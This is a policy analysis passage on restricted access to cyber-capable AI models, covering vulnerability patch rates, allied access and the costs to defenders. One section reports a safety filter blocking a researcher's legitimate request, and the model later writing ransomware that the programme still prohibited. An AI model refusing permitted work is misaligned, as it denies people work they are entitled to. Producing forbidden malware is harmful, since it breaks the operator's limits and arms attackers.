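Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuses the other's, or holds up a company while clearing a competitor in which the president's family has invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened. Just Security notes that the Department of War had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect that the June directive was aimed more at the company than at its models. A published standard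 that applied to every developer would have addressed that suspicion.

Smaller developers complain that they can't prepare for a review whose rules only their larger competitors have read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework, and that groups from both left and right wanted it published.

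Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on a test they had seen, and a detailed account of how a safeguard failed would help attackers. These reasons don't apply to the rules on who decides, how long a decision may take and how a company can appeal.

### Allied defenders

The June directive made no exception for allies. A power company in France needed the same licence as one in Russia, although the French company was far more likely to get it. The directive came ten days after Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing internationally. The exemption of 26 June covered the approved partners' foreign employees but not foreign partners. A German engineer at an approved American electricity company could use Mythos 5 again, but a German grid operator could not. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access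 for partners abroad.

Britain's government had better access to the models than its companies did. The AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview by April and helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. At the end of May, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that British banks had not yet arranged access to Mythos. Kutler and Weldon quote him objecting to "a single sort of national approach" because banks are so closely connected that an attack on one country's banks can spread to another's. For example, an American bank that has fixed its own software can still lose money when a British bank it deals with stops making payments.

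The institute's results from December help answer one of Conner's questions. The institute had access to both Astra models without their cyber safeguards, so the framework evidently doesn't prevent all sharing with Britain. That access lets a government learn what a model can do, but it doesn't give hospitals or ports a tool for finding flaws in their own software. To get such a tool, defenders in Britain and the European Union mostly have to apply to American companies, and they could lose access as suddenly as Glasswing's foreign partners did in June.

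Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* treats this as a question of sovereignty. Within weeks of the order, the American government had shaped the release of two of the most powerful models, and other countries' access depended on the outcome. An ally unwilling to accept this can build its own model, which few could do quickly, or use an open-weight one. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and RANE warns that American limits may help Chinese companies sell their models abroad.

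### Models outside the government's reach

Lutnick's letter worked within hours because every request to Fable 5 went through Anthropic's service or a cloud company that sold it. Open-weight models have no such point of control. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export rules can limit the risks of these models only at the right chokepoints.

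Governments can intervene at the export of advanced chips, as the United States already does by limiting sales to China. They can also intervene before a model is published, when a government could tell a developer in its own country not to release the weights. The United States could have done this with Amazon before Ergo came out on 1 December, but it had no comparable power over Moonshot, in Beijing, when that company released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

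## How much time restricted access buys, and what it costs defenders

No vetting scheme or export rule can keep a model's hacking ability from attackers forever, because somebody will eventually publish the weights of an equally capable model. People who defend restriction therefore mostly argue that it delays attackers. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that limiting Mythos to selected partners had given defenders "a window of time" to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers.

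The argument holds only if attackers have nothing as good as the restricted model during the delay, defenders fix flaws faster than attackers catch up, and the fixes are installed on the computers people use.

### A thousand flaws

Suppose the software that hospitals, banks and governments use contains 1,000 serious flaws that a new model can find, and only defenders have the model. Each month they fix 15% of the flaws that remain, which is 150 in the first month and 128 in the second. About 614 remain after three months and 377 after six. An attacker who gets an equally good model after six months can find 377 flaws instead of 1,000. If access leaks after one month, the attacker can find 850.

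Defenders gain the most in the early months, fixing 386 flaws in the first three and only 237 in the next three. But an attacker needs only a few flaws, sometimes just one. If a hospital's systems contain five of the original thousand, the chance that defenders have fixed all five after six months is about 9%. If programmers also add 50 serious flaws a month, about 585 remain after six months, and the total never falls below 333, because at that level new flaws appear as fast as defenders fix old ones.

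The harm from a leak depends on who gets the model and how they use it, but the example treats a leak as all or nothing. The Discord group had access to Mythos Preview from the day it was announced but reportedly never used it for hacking, so defenders probably lost little. A leak to one intelligence service would endanger that service's targets, but other attackers would still be delayed.

### How many flaws defenders have fixed

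Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mythos Preview had found at least 271 of them, 180 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. One bug Mozilla described from this work was 20 years old. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla had built a system for sorting, testing and releasing fixes before it got the model.

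Few open-source projects have anything like that. Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November lists 37,966 possible flaws its models had found in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, most of which Anthropic had sent without outside review, and had replied to 3,635.

The table compares these figures with earlier ones. The May figures come from Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from a copy of the dashboard on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026).

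| Software | Date | Found or reported | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150, flaws found by Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 271 | 271 |
| Glasswing partners' software, high or critical severity | 22 May | Over 10,000 | Not given |
| Code scanned by Claude Security customers | Three weeks to 22 May | Not given | Over 2,100 |
| Open-source projects, high or critical severity | 22 May | 530 | 75 |
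| Open-source projects, all severities | 22 May | 1,596 | 97 |
| Open-source projects, all severities | 2 November | 5,087 | 629 |

Between the last two dates, open-source projects patched 532 flaws, or about 100 a month. Roughly 3,000 reported flaws were awaiting a patch at any one time, so projects patched a little over 3% of them each month. At that rate, about 820 of the example's 1,000 hypothetical flaws would remain unpatched after six months, rather than 377. Anthropic says it probably misses some patches that projects release without an advisory. Even if the true rate were twice as high, about 660 would remain.

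By 22 May, maintainers had patched 14% of the flaws rated high or critical but only about 2% of the rest, so they were evidently fixing the more dangerous ones first. Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure can't include the flaws nobody had patched yet, which were the great majority.

In an outside check around the start of September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Of the flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic has since stopped counting many reported flaws that it found were duplicates of its own other findings, so some totals fell between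 October and November (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). These problems don't change the general picture, but the 3% figure is only a rough estimate.

The delay is long mainly because people have to read the reports. Assessing one can take hours or days, according to CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026). At one working day each, the 5,087 reports would take about 23 years of one person's time before anyone wrote a patch. Those hours could be funded fairly easily, but often only a handful of people know a program well enough to do the work well. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

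### Whether attackers had to wait

Restricted access probably delayed attackers only briefly in finding flaws. On 3 April, four days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Willison (2026) quoted the developer Willy Tarreau on the growth in reports to the Linux kernel's security mailing list. Tarreau said the list had received two or three reports a week two years earlier, but by spring 2026 was getting five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day, two people would report the same bug after finding it with different tools. If two honest researchers can find the same flaw that easily, an attacker probably can too.

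Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. The security company depthfirst says its system found 12 more flaws in FFmpeg using previous-generation models and about $1,000 of computing. Depthfirst was advertising its own product, but withholding Mythos Preview wouldn't stop an attacker from building a similar system.

Restricting access delayed attackers more in writing exploits, where Mythos Preview was far ahead of other models in April. In June Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind on security tasks that summer. If that lag held, the delay would end between August and November 2026. The attacks that Britain's cyber agency saw this autumn used old weaknesses, so they are poor evidence of whether attackers lacked a better model or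 didn't need one.

### Flaws that stay open after the patch

The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the project releases a fix, but Anthropic notes that people may not have installed it. On a computer that nobody has updated for six months, all 1,000 flaws in the example are still open, and attackers can now learn about 623 of them by studying the fixes.

Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. It can't hide the fix itself, though, and open-weight models can already turn some Firefox fixes into exploits. A month with 423 fixes therefore gives attackers many more leads than a month with 30.

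Most people's browsers update themselves within days, but a water company may not update its control equipment until the next planned shutdown, and some of that equipment will never get an update. A joint report by three security organisations concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them, according to CyberScoop. The delay from restricting access may leave the slowest updaters worse off for a while, because defenders use it to publish fixes that those users don't install.

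### The costs to defenders

Filters that stop attackers also stop some honest work. In April a security researcher asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in some new settings of Git, a program that tracks changes to code, and a filter blocked the request. Anthropic approved him for its verification programme a few days later. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reports that the model then wrote ransomware for him, although the approval email had told him this was still prohibited. This is one person's experience in the programme's first weeks. But in June Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of research product management, acknowledged that Fable 5's cautious settings might also divert legitimate security work to a weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). In October Anthropic was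 still warning approved users that some permitted work might be blocked.

Other defenders had to wait. Anthropic offered Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, access to Mythos Preview, and he signed the contract, but weeks later he still had no access. Eventually someone else ran the model on curl and sent him the results, as he recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. He didn't much mind, because he had no time to experiment with the model anyway. A small security-testing firm would lose more by waiting, since its larger competitors could offer clients a service that it couldn't.

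CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, was the most surprising organisation to lack access, since many infrastructure operators rely on it to tell them which threats to deal with first. On 21 April Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA didn't have Mythos Preview, although the National Security Agency was using it and part of the Commerce Department was reportedly testing it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model, and the public reports don't explain why the agency had no access. CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff, which left it poorly prepared to use a new tool.

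CISA got full access in early June, about two months after the launch. An official told Defense One that the White House had still not given the agency clear instructions for using the model (*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026). By July the agency was using Mythos to look for flaws, according to a Reuters story cited in Expert Insights' *US National Cybersecurity Agency Using Anthropic’s Mythos For Bug Hunting*. No public evidence links a successful attack to the delay.

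Defenders also depend on the judgement of companies that profit from deciding who gets access. Axios described organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Anthropic didn't publish a full list of the organisations it chose (Tech Brew, *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*), so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had left out an important one. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company was asking people to trust its results without giving details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but it could have done that and still published the full list of partners.

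The contracts also caused concern. Quartz (2026) reported that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent dangers. If one bank finds a flaw in software that every bank uses, a confidentiality clause could leave the others exposed while lawyers discuss whether it can warn them.

### What has changed since April

Several of these complaints are at least partly out of date. Individuals can now apply to Anthropic for reduced safeguards, and companies can have Mythos scan their own code. The listed price has also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview to a starting price of $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

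Anthropic's support for open-source projects has grown as well. It gave $4 million in cash in April, and in August it announced a $35 million fund for patching flaws, automating scans and patches, and trying new ways to make software safer. The fund provides Claude credits, which projects can use to write and test patches but not to pay volunteers for their time. It is starting with a few large grants, so most small projects will have to wait.

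A shared organisation may help more with the shortage of people. In June the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, a shared response team for important open-source software to which companies contribute engineers and money. Akrites also has a single process for reporting flaws, so three companies that find the same bug could trigger one investigation instead of three.

Free scanning moves some of the work from finding flaws to assessing them. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl project joined Anthropic's scanning service at the end of October. On 5 November it received one email about 45 possible vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Anthropic's analysis rated one of the 45 as medium severity and the rest as low. Stenberg had asked for the scan and thought someone else would probably have found the flaws otherwise. But curl had just brought a release forward to 14 October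 because of one significant flaw, and that release also fixed 21 others (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

The companies still decide who gets access. In its April launch announcement, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be the best place for large security projects of this kind in the medium term. Such a body could hear appeals from rejected applicants, which nobody outside the companies can do now.

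### The case for letting more people in

The owners of code are usually best placed to fix its flaws. Claude Security customers, using the public model Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic explained that companies were mostly fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower reporting process. A company that can't scan its own code has to wait for someone else to do it, while attackers can use older or open-weight models without anyone's permission.

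Supporters of wider release can also argue that the work will eventually end. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reported Mozilla's argument that "the defects are finite", meaning that defenders could eventually find them all. If so, it makes sense to have as many people as possible work through them quickly. Curl's experience makes the same optimism about other projects hard to justify, since its scans kept finding flaws months after Mythos Preview had confirmed only one. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, noted that programmers keep adding flaws when they fix bugs and write new features.

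Wider release also shortens the delay. In the example, if it gave attackers the model after three months instead of six, defenders would have to fix about 28% of the remaining flaws each month, nearly twice the earlier rate, to end up with the same 377 unfixed flaws. Companies with their own engineers and a backlog of unscanned code could plausibly do this, but volunteers who already have more reports than they can read are very unlikely to manage it.

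Most people who fix vulnerabilities also don't need everything Mythos can do. Mozilla, for example, generally doesn't build exploits for the bugs it finds. It assumes any serious memory error could be dangerous and fixes it. For defenders who work this way, a tool like Claude Security may be enough. It wouldn't be enough for penetration testers, or for maintainers who want proof that a bug matters before they spend time fixing it.

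### The case for holding models back longer

Each new user of a less restricted model is another person whom an attacker can bribe or hack, and Mythos Preview leaked on its first day, when only about 50 organisations had access. More users would also find more flaws, and maintainers already have more than they can deal with. A developer could instead keep its strongest model to itself and a few partners until maintainers catch up on patches. This option became more attractive after the December tests, in which the Astra models broke into a hardened network without help, because a leak would now do more harm than it would have in April.

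Waiting for open-source projects to patch the 4,458 reported flaws still open in November would take nearly four years at about 100 patches a month, even if nobody reported another flaw. No developer can hold back its rivals for that long. The surge in reports also began before Mythos Preview, as the Linux figures show. Mozilla had found many new flaws with Opus 4.6, which was already on sale to the public, so withholding the strongest model wouldn't reduce maintainers' workload much.

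A shorter delay of a few months for each big jump in ability is easier to justify. The makers of browsers, operating systems and phones can fix many vulnerabilities in that time, and their updates reach most users automatically. Neglected open-source libraries benefit little from the same delay. To help them, it would probably be better to fund maintainers before lengthening the delay.

### Which attackers the delay affects

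Withholding a model hinders the strongest state intelligence services least. They employ expert researchers, can buy or steal findings, and in China's case can use domestic models that are months behind. Fixing vulnerabilities does hurt them. For example, a spy agency may have been saving one of the old Firefox flaws for years, and Mozilla's April release would have made it useless on every updated browser. Defenders get that benefit only if they have a strong model and the staff to act on its findings.

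Restricting access should matter more for states with money but few researchers. A model that writes working exploits overnight would let such a state do work it now has to buy from brokers or contractors. If the state can't use the model for six months, it has to keep buying that work at a higher price, and some of the flaws the model would have found will be gone by then. A stolen account could give the state access sooner.

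For most criminals, old flaws and stolen passwords work well enough, so an extra six months without the best model changes little. They may gain from the surge in patches, since cheap open-weight models can help them attack anyone who hasn't updated. Groups like Cl0p are an exception because they have repeatedly used zero-days in file-transfer products. The delay could stop the next such attack if the product's maker uses the time to search its code and customers install the fix before Cl0p gets an equally good model.
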